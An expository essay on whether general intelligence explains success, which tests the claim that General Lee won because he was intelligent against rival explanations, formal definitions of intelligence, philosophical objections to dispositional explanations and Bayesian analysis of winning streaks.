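# Does general intelligence explain success in tasks and conquests?

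## The claim, its rivals and three meanings of intelligence

People often explain a success by the intelligence of whoever achieved it. Biographers do this for generals and inventors, some historians have done it for whole empires, and researchers now do it for artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They usually mean general intelligence, an ability that helps its owner succeed at many unrelated kinds of task. Such an explanation can identify a real cause of the success, but it can also merely restate the success in flattering terms.

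A convenient claim to test is "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent", which comes from a 2012 exchange on the forum LessWrong about the post *The Futility of Intelligence*. Robert E. Lee commanded the main Confederate army in Virginia during the American Civil War, and he beat larger Union armies several times before he surrendered in 1865. The sentence both describes Lee as intelligent and explains his victories by his intelligence. The explanation could be wrong even if the description is right, for example if Lee was brilliant but won because his opponents blundered.

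### What else could have won the battles

Rival explanations are other causes that could have produced the same victories. They leave different traces in the record.

| Rival | What we should find if it won the battles |
|---|---|
| Numbers | Lee wins when he has more men and loses when he has fewer. Other generals with the same advantage win about as often. |
| Equipment | Victories follow the better guns and supplies, whoever commands, and stop once the enemy has the same. |
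| Allies | Victories depend on other forces turning up, and stop when those forces leave. |
| The enemy's errors | Other generals beat the same opponents too. Lee's record gets worse when a better commander takes over on the other side. |
| Specific skill | Lee wins the kind of battle he has trained for, and shows no unusual ability in unfamiliar kinds of work. |
| Luck | Past victories tell us little about the next one. The turning points are accidents that nobody planned. |

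If general intelligence explained Lee's success, he should do well even without a material advantage, and also at problems quite unlike battles.

Some of these rival explanations are easier to check than others. Historians can count soldiers and guns, and since Lee usually had the smaller army, total numbers are a poor explanation of his victories. Detecting luck takes a series of battles, because a single lucky win can look the same as a skilful one. Specific skill is the hardest to test, because a man who has studied war for decades may win battles whether or not he has any wider ability. Another victory of the same kind therefore does little to distinguish specific skill from general intelligence.

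A rival explanation can still involve intelligence. A general may outnumber the enemy at the decisive spot because he worked out where that spot would be, and the enemy may blunder because the general set a trap. An advantage competes with intelligence as an explanation if an ordinary commander in Lee's place would also have had it, but if it took Lee's planning to create it, the advantage is how his intelligence won the battle.

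### Intelligence as reaching goals

What the sentence about Lee means also depends on the meaning of "intelligent". One meaning, which can be called the goal-achieving sense, is the ability to reach goals in many environments. The best-known formal version comes from two computer scientists, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what ten definitions by psychologists had in common and found that these involved an individual dealing with an environment, a goal to succeed at, and circumstances that the individual could not fully foresee. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

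The agent and the environment take turns. The environment supplies an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, a player who always guesses one head wins half the time, and a player who always guesses two wins a quarter of the time. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. The goal is whatever brings reward, so it depends on the game.

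The formula adds up an agent's results over all such games:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, read "upsilon of pi", is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.
- $\pi$ is the agent. The formula describes it purely by its behaviour, as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
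- $\mu$ is one environment: a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward after any such history.
- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. The sign $\sum$ means that we add up the results over the whole set.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, averaged over the chance events in it.
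- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The set contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They want agents that reason this way to score higher on average.

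The weighting strongly favors simple environments. In a hypothetical example, an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, and one of 20 bits has a weight of roughly one in a million. An agent that collects only a tenth of the reward in the simple environment adds about a hundred times as much to its score as an agent that collects all of it in the complex one. This is why Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score. It could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward, and mostly repeats the best one, scores higher.

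Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. The ranking of two agents can also change with the reference computer used to measure program length, a problem that Legg and Hutter acknowledge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the definition. This disagreement is serious because the ranking depends heavily on the weights. If we gave most of the weight to environments that resemble nineteenth-century battlefields, a specialist in war would rank much higher.

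### Intelligence as a test score

In the test-score sense, intelligence is performance on a varied set of mental tests. Alfred Binet devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905. Its thirty short tasks included naming parts of the body, comparing weights, counting coins and remembering digits. Today's IQ tests combine verbal and non-verbal tasks, and their makers scale the results so that the average is 100. An IQ therefore shows how a person performed relative to other people. Psychologists use a statistical factor, *g*, to summarise how far scores on the different tests rise and fall together.

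The scores are interesting mainly because they correlate with other things, such as later results at school. Two quantities correlate when people who are high on one tend to be high on the other. A correlation ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 the two rise together in an exact straight line, at 0 there is no such tendency, and below 0 people who are high on one tend to be low on the other.

Even a fairly high correlation between two tests leaves a good deal of doubt about how any one person will score. Suppose two tests each have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and their scores correlate at 0.5. People who score 115 on the first test will average about 107.5 on the second. If the scores follow a bell curve, more than a quarter of those people will score below 100 on the second test.

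A correlation also does not identify a cause. Among schoolchildren, height correlates with reading ability, because older children are both taller and better at reading. And a correlation in the whole population can be much weaker among generals or heads of state, who differ less from one another after years of selection.

### Intelligence as inner processes

In the mechanism sense, intelligence is the set of inner processes, such as learning, memory and planning, that produce good performance. A statement signed by 52 experts, quoted by Legg and Hutter, comes close to this when it lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of such capacities and leave open which ones an agent needs.

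A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows the difference. Imagine a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table of prepared answers. Nobody could build a table that large, but it is logically possible, and the machine could pass for a thinking person without working anything out. In the mechanism sense, it is unintelligent. Legg and Hutter accept that any such machine is intelligent if it does well across a wide range of environments, regardless of how it does so.

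### Can the claim about Lee be false?

The test-score version of the claim is that Lee would have done well on a set of mental tests, and that whatever the tests measure helped him win. That could easily be false, and it can't be checked directly because Lee died in 1870, thirty-five years before Binet's test. The mechanism version is that Lee won because he foresaw, remembered and planned better than other commanders. This could also be false, but orders and dispatches offer some evidence. They might show that he planned his actions in advance, or that they were confused but turned out well.

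In the goal-achieving version, intelligence is the ability to reach one's goals. Lee wanted to win battles and did, so he evidently had some of that ability and was intelligent to that extent. If the claim means only this, no investigation of his victories could overturn it.

In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concedes that he had more or less defined intelligence as power, and that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A definition closer to the test-score sense avoids this result, but then the link with power looks weak. Patel thinks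 power comes largely from authority and trust, and he suspects, without giving figures, that skill with abstract concepts correlates with extreme power even less than height does.

Legg and Hutter had noticed a version of the difficulty in animals. They remark that bacteria might be the most intelligent life on earth if survival or number of offspring were the measure of success.

### Does a wider definition remove the circle?

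A defender of the goal-achieving sense can answer that the Stalin example leaves out most of the definition. Stalin's career was a single run through one environment, while the formula covers infinitely many, none of which can add more to the score than its own weight. Each environment also sets the same goals for everyone, so a physicist who never wanted to govern a country loses no points for not governing one.

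The formula also uses expected reward, so a lucky result earns no extra credit. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and points to them one at a time. If the player says yes, the questioner hands over the note, and if the player says no, he keeps it. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will be saying yes, but the questioner shoots anyone who says yes to that one. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say no and survive, but yes was still the intelligent answer given what players knew at the time.

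A measure of intelligence can avoid counting an inherited army in two ways. In Legg and Hutter's scheme, a ruler's army, treasury and police belong to the environment, so a fair comparison of two people would put each of them in the ruler's position and then each in a clerk's. Legg and Hutter don't mark an agent down for using more computing power, however, arguing that a rat with human abilities would not be more intelligent than a human merely because its brain is smaller. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took a different view in 2008. As *[SEQ RERUN] Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* summarises it, intelligence is the power to steer outcomes divided by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier design work that went into the system.

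This answer separates intelligence from power by definition, so Stalin may have been less intelligent than some of his prisoners. It also means the claim about Lee could be false, since a general might win every battle and still, like Deep Blue, have a low overall score.

It helps much less with the explanation. Nobody observed Lee in more than a few kinds of environment, and he and his opponents did not have equal starts. If our only evidence that Lee could reach goals in general is that he won his battles, then using that ability to explain his victories is still circular, even though the definition no longer is. We would need evidence of the ability from something other than the victories.

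The formula also needs a clean line between the agent, $\pi$, and the environment, $\mu$. One can usually draw this line for a program on a computer. For Lee, it is unclear on which side to put his military education, his reputation among his own soldiers, or the officers he had chosen. If we count all of these as part of Lee, we end up counting much of his power as intelligence.

### What people ordinarily mean

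Most people who call a military general intelligent use the word informally. In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Devin Curry (2021) argues that they mean the general is better than most people at solving intellectual problems that the speaker thinks are worth solving.

Curry's main example comes from Usenge in Kenya, where the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko tested children's knowledge of herbal medicine. More than 95% of the children suffered from parasitic illnesses, and they used the remedies on themselves and others. Skill with the remedies had no correlation with scores on a test of abstract reasoning, and a negative correlation with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of the school. Many families in the village saw little use in formal schooling, and neighbours might think a child who was always reading was a bit dull. Curry concludes that a Californian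 teacher could call a child skilled with the remedies unintelligent while her uncle calls her clever, and neither would be wrong, because they have different problems in mind.

On Curry's account, the child's ability to solve a given kind of problem is a real pattern in her behaviour, whatever anyone thinks of it. Only whether it counts as intelligence depends on the judge, so a judge can still be wrong about whether she has the ability. The uncle, for example, would be mistaken if the girl could not tell one herb from another.

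The account explains how people can agree on every fact about Lee and still disagree about whether he was intelligent. An admirer who cares about battlefield manoeuvre calls him intelligent. A critic who thinks the problem worth solving was winning the war, which Lee lost, may not. The account allows both to be right, which is a weakness, since they would probably insist that they were contradicting each other.

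Curry also cites evidence that people across cultures connect intelligence with *earned* success. Someone who says that Lee won because he was intelligent is therefore partly denying that he won through numbers or luck. But if the speaker has only battles in mind, "intelligent" just means "good at battles", which is a specific skill. Curry holds that ordinary speakers are not speculating about mechanisms in the head, so anyone who moves from the everyday judgement to a claim about Lee's IQ or working memory has changed the subject.

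### Meaning, truth and prediction

People arguing about Lee tend to mix up three questions: whether calling him intelligent means anything, whether it is true, and whether it helps predict what he would do in a new situation.

Calling Lee intelligent means something if some possible discovery would make the speaker take it back. If letters turned up showing that a subordinate had drawn up all of Lee's plans, someone who still called Lee intelligent purely because he had won would only be repeating that he had won. A meaningful claim may still be false, and finding out takes evidence about Lee, which an analysis of the word "intelligent" can't supply.

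A true description of an ability may not support a prediction. Deep Blue was good at chess, but Legg and Hutter point out that if someone had changed the rules, it would have been useless until people reworked it, while Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. We can also predict well without identifying any ability. A gambler who always backs the side that won the last battle will usually be right for as long as that side has the bigger army. To predict how Lee would have managed a fleet or a railway company, we would need to know whether his ability carried over to other kinds of work, and his record in Virginia is weak evidence of that.

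## When naming an ability explains an outcome

The sentence about Lee was a reply to the LessWrong user XiXiDu, who wrote *The Futility of Intelligence* and thought that "intelligence" explains nothing. People had often told him that an artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI system with abilities as broad as a person's) would have an "intelligence advantage", as if that explained the advantage. He complained that hearing this doesn't help anyone make new predictions about what the system would do.

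He did not object to explanations that name a procedure. If someone says that a computer sorted a list by running quicksort, a standard sorting method, a programmer can follow the method step by step and see why the list ends up sorted. Saying that the computer sorted the list by thinking gives the programmer no steps to follow.

### Deleting the word

XiXiDu proposed two tests for sentences that offer intelligence as an explanation. The first is to delete the word and see whether the sentence loses any information. One of his examples was the prediction that an AI will take over the world by using its superhuman intelligence to invent nanotechnology. Without the reference to intelligence, the prediction is that the AI will take over the world by inventing nanotechnology, which seems just as informative. The second test is to replace "intelligence" with "magic". The claim that a superhuman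 magic uses the internet to get hold of physical machinery sounds sillier than the same claim about a superhuman intelligence, but XiXiDu thought that both claims convey the same knowledge and fit the same outcomes.

One commenter found a flaw in the deletion test. It works on the nanotechnology sentence because that sentence already states how the AI will win. But another prediction might be that the AI will take over by using its superhuman intelligence to do something no human can foresee. Deleting "superhuman intelligence" leaves only the claim that the AI will take over by doing something unforeseeable. Most unforeseeable actions would not conquer anything, so we still need a name for whatever enables the AI to find one of the few that would.

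The same goes for Lee. "Lee used his intelligence to attack the enemy's exposed flank" loses little if we cut the intelligence, because the attack on the flank is the informative part. If we cut the reason from "Lee won because he was intelligent", we are left only with the fact that Lee won. This test can identify words that add little, but a word can pass it without explaining anything. "Lee won because he was born under a lucky star" also loses its only stated reason when we cut the star.

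Another commenter compared intelligence to iron ore. Before modern chemistry, people could describe iron ore only as rock of a certain appearance that yields iron when treated in a certain way. Calling a rock iron ore did not explain why it yielded iron, but it helped smelters choose which rocks to put in the furnace, and they could be wrong about any particular rock. Similarly, naming an ability can give some information even when the ability is unexplained.

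### The cheetah and the general

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, then writing as Yvain, answered XiXiDu with the example of a cheetah that wins a race. Someone who says it won because it was fast is denying that it had a head start, that its competitors weren't trying, or that it cheated. Alexander read the sentence about Lee the same way, as ruling out overwhelming numbers, luck and superior technology, and concluded that the word is perfectly meaningful in that sentence.

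Alexander also argued that an explanation doesn't always need to include the underlying mechanism. We could go on to explain the cheetah's speed by its limb muscles and metabolism, and Lee's intelligence, presumably, by the connections in his brain. But nobody insists that a history of the First World War start with the electrons in the brain of Gavrilo Princip, the assassin whose shots set it off. For Alexander, an explanation is fake only if it accounts for something by citing something else on the same level.

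This reply shows less than it seems to, because someone can deny that there was a head start without having checked for one. A spectator who reaches the track just in time to see the cheetah finish first might call it fast only because it won. His remark has content and may well be true, but he has no more reason to believe that the cheetah is fast than that it had a head start.

He could easily get a reason, because anyone can time a cheetah running alone. A commenter who otherwise liked Alexander's reply doubted that there is a comparable test for generals. The commenter thought a crude simulation of a battle could include troop numbers directly and, with more difficulty, technology, by allowing for a higher rate of fire, faster supply lines and better communications. But the commenter could not see how to quantify tactical ability, or luck, except by pitting generals against each other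 repeatedly, which is how chess and go players get their ratings.

An ability can help explain a win even if we can measure it only by results, as long as those results come from other occasions. A chess rating comes entirely from the results of games, but it can help explain why a player won today if today's game did not go into the rating. Likewise, a cheetah's time when running alone can help explain why it won a race. This is harder with generals, mostly because they fight so few battles, with different armies and on different ground. The commenters went on to argue about how many wins in a row would prove anything.

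Alexander suggested some evidence that doesn't require more battles: whether other generals thought the man's tactics brilliant or stupid, whether he was good at chess and wargames, and what grades he got at West Point, the American military academy. Such evidence can be used to estimate tactical ability, but less directly than a stopwatch can be used to measure speed. A wargame score is evidence about battles only if people who do well in wargames also tend to do well in war, which would have to be shown. Timing a runner alone doesn't have this problem, because running alone and running in a race are nearly the same activity.

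Another suggestion from the same discussion was to record predictions and compare them with events. It takes much more luck to get a detailed forecast right than to tell a convincing story afterwards. If, the night before a battle, a general writes down where the enemy will attack and is right, he has given evidence of foresight even if he loses.

### Molière's opium

Philosophers know this dispute from a scene in Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which doctors ask a candidate for their profession why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit him.

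"Dormitive virtue" has been a byword for bad explanation ever since. The philosopher Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, thinks the matter less simple, partly because there are several different things one might try to explain by citing such a power. Her three forms carry over to intelligence like this:

| Form | With opium | With intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| General claim | Opium reliably induces sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. | Lee reliably won battles because he had the intelligence to win battles. |
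| Single case | Laura fell asleep because she took opium, which has a sleep-inducing power. | The army won this battle because its commander was Lee, who was intelligent. |
| Contrast | Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura took opium, which has a sleep-inducing power, and Sarah did not. | Lee's army did better than a neighbouring army against the same enemy because Lee was more intelligent than the neighbouring commander. |

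The general claim, that opium reliably induces sleep because it has the power to do so, is the weakest. Our only reason for thinking opium has this power is that it reliably induces sleep. The explanation of the single case is better because it includes an event that might not have happened. Laura took opium, but she could have fallen asleep from exhaustion instead. We still have to guess what she would have done without the drug.

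The contrast is the strongest because Sarah gives us some idea of that. If the two women were equally tired and went to bed at the same time in the same room, neither fatigue nor the surroundings can explain the difference between them. Taylor notes that philosophers object mainly to the general claim. Under some theories of causation, the single case is at least a partial explanation. The philosopher Barbara Vetter gives powers a central role in contrasts.

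However, the opium example doesn't translate perfectly to intelligence. We can find out from the bottle that Laura took opium, without checking whether she slept. We can't observe Lee's intelligence so directly, and if we infer it from his army's better results, the contrast explains as little as the candidate's answer.

### Circular, mysterious or short of detail

The oldest objection to explaining an outcome by naming an ability is that the explanation is circular. In 1665 the English writer Joseph Glanvill called the claim that fire burns by virtue of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke said in 1689 that talk of faculties amounts to saying that digestion is performed by something able to digest. An explanation has to cite something other than the fact it explains, and these explanations seem only to restate that fact.

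A defender can answer that the power is whatever in the opium produces the pattern of sleeping, not the pattern itself. Opium in a locked cupboard puts nobody to sleep, but it would if someone took it. Likewise, an officer who never gets a command wins no battles, but he may still be gifted.

This avoids the circularity, but the critic will now ask what the something is. If the defender can add only that it makes people sleepy, he has posited a hidden thing that nobody knows anything else about. The philosopher Nelson Goodman listed tendencies of this kind, along with angels and devils, among the things we should not accept without an explanation. Taylor observes that the two objections work together, because a defender who answers the charge of circularity then faces the charge of mystery.

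General intelligence might explain an outcome in a way that the dormitive virtue cannot, because it would be, if it exists, a single ability behind many performances. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche complained that his colleagues gave fire a separate faculty for everything it does, such as drying things, hardening them and softening them. We would be doing the same if we credited Lee with one faculty for winning battles, another for building bridges and a third for learning languages. If one ability lay behind all three, we could learn something about his battles from his bridges, and the ability would be less mysterious because we could study it in more than one field. This works only if people who perform well in one field tend to perform well in others, which we would have to check by observation.

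The remaining objection is that the explanation lacks causal detail. The philosopher Jennifer McKitrick points out that we now know opium contains alkaloids such as morphine, which resemble substances the body makes and bind to receptors in the brain. Some philosophers think that once we know the chemistry, opium's power to cause sleep explains nothing further. By that standard, "Lee was intelligent" is a placeholder for an account of how he judged terrain, what he remembered about his opponents and how he chose between plans.

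Naming an ability can still identify where the cause lies, even if the name is only a placeholder for an explanation. The candidate's answer at least locates the cause of sleep in the opium rather than in the sleepers or the room. Saying that Lee won by intelligence similarly directs historians to his decisions and away from troop numbers and arms production, and this could turn out to be wrong. When the chemists found out how opium induces sleep, they did not show that it lacks the power to do so.

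Taylor proposes that a good explanation must report something the outcome really depends on, and that the kind of dependence must suit the people asking. She deliberately gives no final verdict on the candidate. Doctors usually want a mechanism because it shows them where to intervene. Metaphysicians sometimes accept a power as an explanation. Alexander Bird, for example, explains the absence of ten-ton uranium spheres by uranium's disposition to chain-react and explode before it reaches that weight. Bird thinks nothing underlies the most basic powers, but nobody believes this of intelligence, so his view is not much help with Lee.

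How useful it is to name an ability depends on who is asking. A government choosing between two generals for its next campaign benefits from knowing that one is more able, but a staff college that wants to train more generals like him can do very little with that information until someone finds out what he did differently.

### Skinner's charge

B. F. Skinner, probably the most influential behaviourist of the twentieth century, applied Molière's charge to intelligence. Behaviourists wanted psychology to study observable behaviour instead of inner states. In *Why Organisms Behave*, a chapter of his 1953 textbook, he compared the remark that a man "behaves brilliantly because of his intelligence" with the remark that a man plays the piano well because of his musical ability. Skinner thought that each remark describes the same facts twice, though it seems to name a cause, and that people who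 believe they have found the cause stop looking for it.

He blamed grammar for part of this. We begin with "intelligent behaviour", go on to "behaviour which shows intelligence", and end up with "behaviour which is the effect of intelligence". We have turned an adjective into a cause without observing anything new.

Skinner's more careful argument uses thirst. An experimenter deprives an animal of water, the animal becomes thirsty, and it drinks. If we infer the thirst from the drinking, we can't then use the thirst to explain the drinking. Skinner agreed that separate information about the thirst would let us predict the drinking without knowing the animal's history. It would even be preferable to the history, since thirst is a present condition and the history is over, but he thought we seldom, if ever, have it. His argument rules out inferring an inner cause from the behaviour it is meant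 to explain, but it doesn't rule out inner causes themselves. It would allow Lee's intelligence as an explanation if we had other evidence of it.

Skinner did not think intelligence tests supplied that evidence, though he accepted that they predict performance. Epstein (1994), in *Behaviorism*, explains that Skinner regarded both the test score and the later performance as effects of the person's genes and history, so that neither causes the other. Skinner also argued that if you keep adding tasks to a test, it will eventually include the behaviour you wanted to predict, and a real cause could not turn into its own effect. He thought statistical factors such as *g* were no better, because the mathematics only rearranges observations of performance.

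Skinner was right that a test score does not cause a victory, but both could have a common cause inside the person. A fever, for example, can both raise a thermometer reading and make a patient delirious. Whether a test score and a victory share a cause in this way is an open question, which Skinner's argument does not settle.

One of Skinner's own examples also weakens the stronger form of his charge. Mineralogists rank minerals by hardness from 1, for talc, to 10, for diamond. Quartz is at 7, so it scratches everything at 6 or below. Skinner remarked that the number 7 would mean nothing in a world made entirely of quartz, and that physicists explain hardness by molecular structure. He meant to show that IQ is a poor measurement because it, too, only ranks a person within a group. But a jeweller who knew nothing about molecules would still be right to say that a diamond scratched a piece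 of quartz, rather than the other way round, because diamond is harder, and he could support this with other scratch tests.

Skinner did accept "intelligent" in one sense, to mean quick to learn. People differ in how quickly they learn, and a psychologist could in principle measure that rate in one person without reference to anyone else's performance, much as physicists measure how well a metal conducts heat. This is close to the mechanism sense of intelligence.

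Skinner's practical complaint has lasted best. An employer who measures a trait can accept or reject an applicant, but learns nothing about how to improve him. In Epstein's account, Skinner worried that adults who blame a child's poor work on low intelligence will stop looking for better ways to teach the child. Similarly, biographers who call someone a genius may not look for other reasons the person succeeded, such as the work of whoever drew the maps.

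### When the "if" statement is true and the ability is missing

Skinner's charge is strongest if calling someone able is just a short way of saying what he would do. On this view, "sugar is soluble" means that sugar would dissolve if we put it in water, and "Lee was an able general" means that he would win if he fought. The philosopher Elliott Sober argues that this view is mistaken. He describes three theories from different areas of psychology, each of which denies that some disposition exists without questioning the matching "if" statement. If psychologists can coherently do this, then saying that someone has the disposition can't mean the same as the "if" statement.

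The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) gives a stock example from David Lewis of a dish that would break if struck but is not fragile. The dish is made of styrofoam and makes a distinctive sound when struck. A man nearby hates styrofoam so much that he tears the dish apart whenever he hears that sound. Conversely, a fragile glass wrapped in thick packing would survive a blow.

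A foolish general whose opponents have all taken bribes to retreat would win if he fought, though he has no ability. A brilliant general whose couriers always get captured would lose. Some philosophers reply that these cases only show that we stated the condition carelessly, and that the packed glass is disposed to break when struck *without its packing*. By the same reasoning, an able general is one who would win if he fought with working couriers and honest opponents. Either way, we can't tell from a list of victories whether a general had the ability unless we also know the circumstances in which he won them.

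Sober also denies that we must know a disposition's physical basis before we can take it seriously. If he is right, historians don't need a theory of Lee's brain to take his ability seriously. But Sober doesn't accept every explanation that cites a disposition. According to Taylor, Sober denies that an organism's fitness can explain certain outcomes in evolution, even if it causes them, because the explanation would be another appeal to a dormitive virtue.

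### Predicting the winner and not the moves

XiXiDu had said that nobody can predict anything from "intelligence". Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence* tries to show what such a belief does predict. Yudkowsky plays chess too badly to tell Garry Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster. He would guess the same next move for either man, whichever looked best to him. He still believes that Kasparov is the better player, and he expects a game between them to end in a win for Kasparov. That prediction allows a vast number of final positions but also rules out a vast number.

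His other example is a friend driving him to the airport in a strange city. He can't tell whether the friend will turn left or right at the next junction, but he is confident that they will reach the airport, even if he doesn't know where in the city they set out. To be confident, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch his flight, can plan a route, and knows the roads.

This partly answers XiXiDu's complaint. We can believe in an ability, know nothing about how it works, and still make predictions that could prove wrong. But we also have to know the goal. If Kasparov were trying to lose to a child, his skill would lead us to expect him to lose.

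Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* objected that many mindless things reach predictable outcomes through unpredictable steps. A pinball bounces in ways nobody can calculate and then drops into the hole at the bottom. A thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room at about that temperature, although nobody can say when it will next switch on the heating. A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost of the essay, added that a fair coin tossed many times will land heads about half the time.

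Obstacles distinguish the driver from the pinball and the coin. If we block the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, but if we close a road, the driver takes another one and still gets to the airport. The thermostat is a harder case because it also compensates for changes, in this case in the weather. The reader who raised it saw nothing strange about any of these cases, since people and thermostats both vary their actions to keep the result steady. That seems correct, and it means that reaching a goal despite obstacles is a sign of control, which even a very simple device can have over one thing.

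The Kasparov prediction has a similar limit, since it goes from his earlier games of chess to another game of chess.

### Four conditions

The objections and replies suggest when it is legitimate to explain a success by someone's intelligence:

1. The explanation states a contrast. It says who succeeded and who did not, or what happened and what would otherwise have happened.
2. There is independent evidence of the ability, from something other than the success we want to explain.
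3. Someone has looked for rival explanations and found that they do not account for the difference.
4. The explanation predicts something new, preferably in a different kind of task, and the prediction could fail.

An everyday explanation can meet these conditions easily. When we say that a chess champion beat a beginner because she was the better player, the contrast is obvious, her rating comes from other games, both sides start with the same pieces, and we would confidently predict that she would win a rematch. To claim more than that she is good at chess, we would need to predict how she does at something other than chess.

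An explanation can meet all four conditions and still be false. A clever general with the larger army might owe his victory to some other advantage that nobody thought to check. The conditions are meant to exclude explanations that could not have turned out false, or that nobody has tried to test.

Here is an invented case that passes. A parcel company has depots in two similar towns, with the same vans, the same number of drivers and about the same number of parcels. Over a year, Ana's depot delivers 96% of its parcels on time and Ben's delivers 88%. Their boss says Ana's depot did better because she is more intelligent. When the company hired them years earlier, Ana did far better than Ben on a set of unfamiliar reasoning problems. They have equal experience and work equal hours. The boss has them swap depots for six months, and the better results move with Ana, so the town and the drivers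 are not responsible. He then predicts in writing that Ana will make fewer mistakes than Ben when both start on customs paperwork, which neither has ever done, and she does. A sceptic could still suggest that Ana is more careful rather than more intelligent, but the boss can test that too.

Suppose a duke captures a walled town in a week, and his biographer writes that he took it because he was a genius. The biographer's only evidence of genius is the capture itself, and he compares the duke with nobody. He does not mention that fever had killed half the garrison, or that a merchant with a grudge had opened the gates. When the duke fails to take the next town, the biographer blames bad luck, so no result could have counted against the claim. Other evidence might still support it. If letters turned up in which the duke arranged to wait for the fever season and promised the merchant a house,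 we would have some reason to think he captured the town by planning.

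## Skill or luck in a record of victories

According to a popular story, the physicist Enrico Fermi once asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project in the Second World War, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in every hundred, and defined a great general as one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi pointed out that the opposing armies were usually about equal, so a general had a 1 in 2 chance of winning one battle and a 1 in 32 chance, or about three in a hundred, of winning five in a row. He therefore attributed the winning streaks to chance rather than genius.

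The conversation may never have happened. Hunter's *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?* quotes the story from *Out of the Crisis* by the management theorist W. Edwards Deming, who took it from the military historian John Keegan. A contributor to the forum thread *"Great generals" and mathematics* noted that the story does not appear in the memoir by Fermi's wife or in a recent biography of Groves. The astronomer Carl Sagan told a version without Groves, which he had heard in Chicago, where many of the physicists had worked on the bomb.

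The argument doesn't depend on whether the conversation really happened, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose that half of all generals win 60% of their battles and the other half win 40%. Then about 4.4% of them will win their first five, and Groves's rough "three in a hundred" is too imprecise to tell that apart from the 3.1% expected from luck alone. The number of battles matters too. A general who fights ten battles with even odds has an 11% chance of winning at least five in a row, while one who fights only four can't do so.

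Longer runs are more informative. In Sagan's version, Fermi ends by asking whether any general has won ten in a row. If all generals are equal, about 1 in 1,000 will win their first ten battles. If they are divided into the 60% and 40% groups, about 3 in 1,000 will.

### The chance that a winner is skilled

A commenter on *The Futility of Intelligence* imagined a general who wins four seemingly even battles in a row, explains afterwards how he did it, and suggests that people make him president. One in sixteen equally competent generals would have the same record by luck. Scott Alexander replied that, if skill and luck were equally likely to begin with, the record should leave him 93% confident that the general was skilled and 7% that he was lucky. Alexander thought this was too simple and asked what he was missing.

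Alexander confused the chance that luck would produce the record with the chance that luck did produce it. An ordinary general has a one in sixteen chance of winning four battles in a row. The chance that a general with four straight wins is ordinary also depends on how common skilled generals are and how often they would win four in a row. If half of all generals are skilled and skilled generals never lose, subtracting 1/16 from 1 gives nearly the right chance that the general is skilled, but it can be wrong under other assumptions.

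Suppose instead that a skilled general wins 80% of his battles and an ordinary one wins 50%. If half of all generals are skilled, Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

$$P(\text{skilled} \mid \text{4 wins}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.8^4}{0.5 \times 0.8^4 + 0.5 \times 0.5^4} \approx 0.87$$

The top line is the chance that a general is skilled and wins all four. The bottom line adds the chance that he is ordinary and wins all four. The result is 87%, a bit below Alexander's figure.

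Now suppose that only 1 general in 100 is skilled. Of 10,000 generals, 100 are skilled, and about 41 of those win their first four battles. The other 9,900 are ordinary, but about 619 of them also win their first four. So about 660 generals have four straight wins, and only about 6% of them are skilled.

| Wins in a row | Chance of skill if 1 in 2 generals is skilled | If 1 in 10 is | If 1 in 100 is |
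|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 87% | 42% | 6% |
| 8 | 98% | 83% | 30% |
| 12 | 99.6% | 97% | 74% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 95% |

If skill is rare, we need a very long run of victories before we can be confident that a general has it. The probabilities in the table also depend on how much better the skilled generals are. If they win only 60% of their battles, a general with four straight wins is 67% likely to be skilled, even when half of all generals are.

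### The winners we hear about

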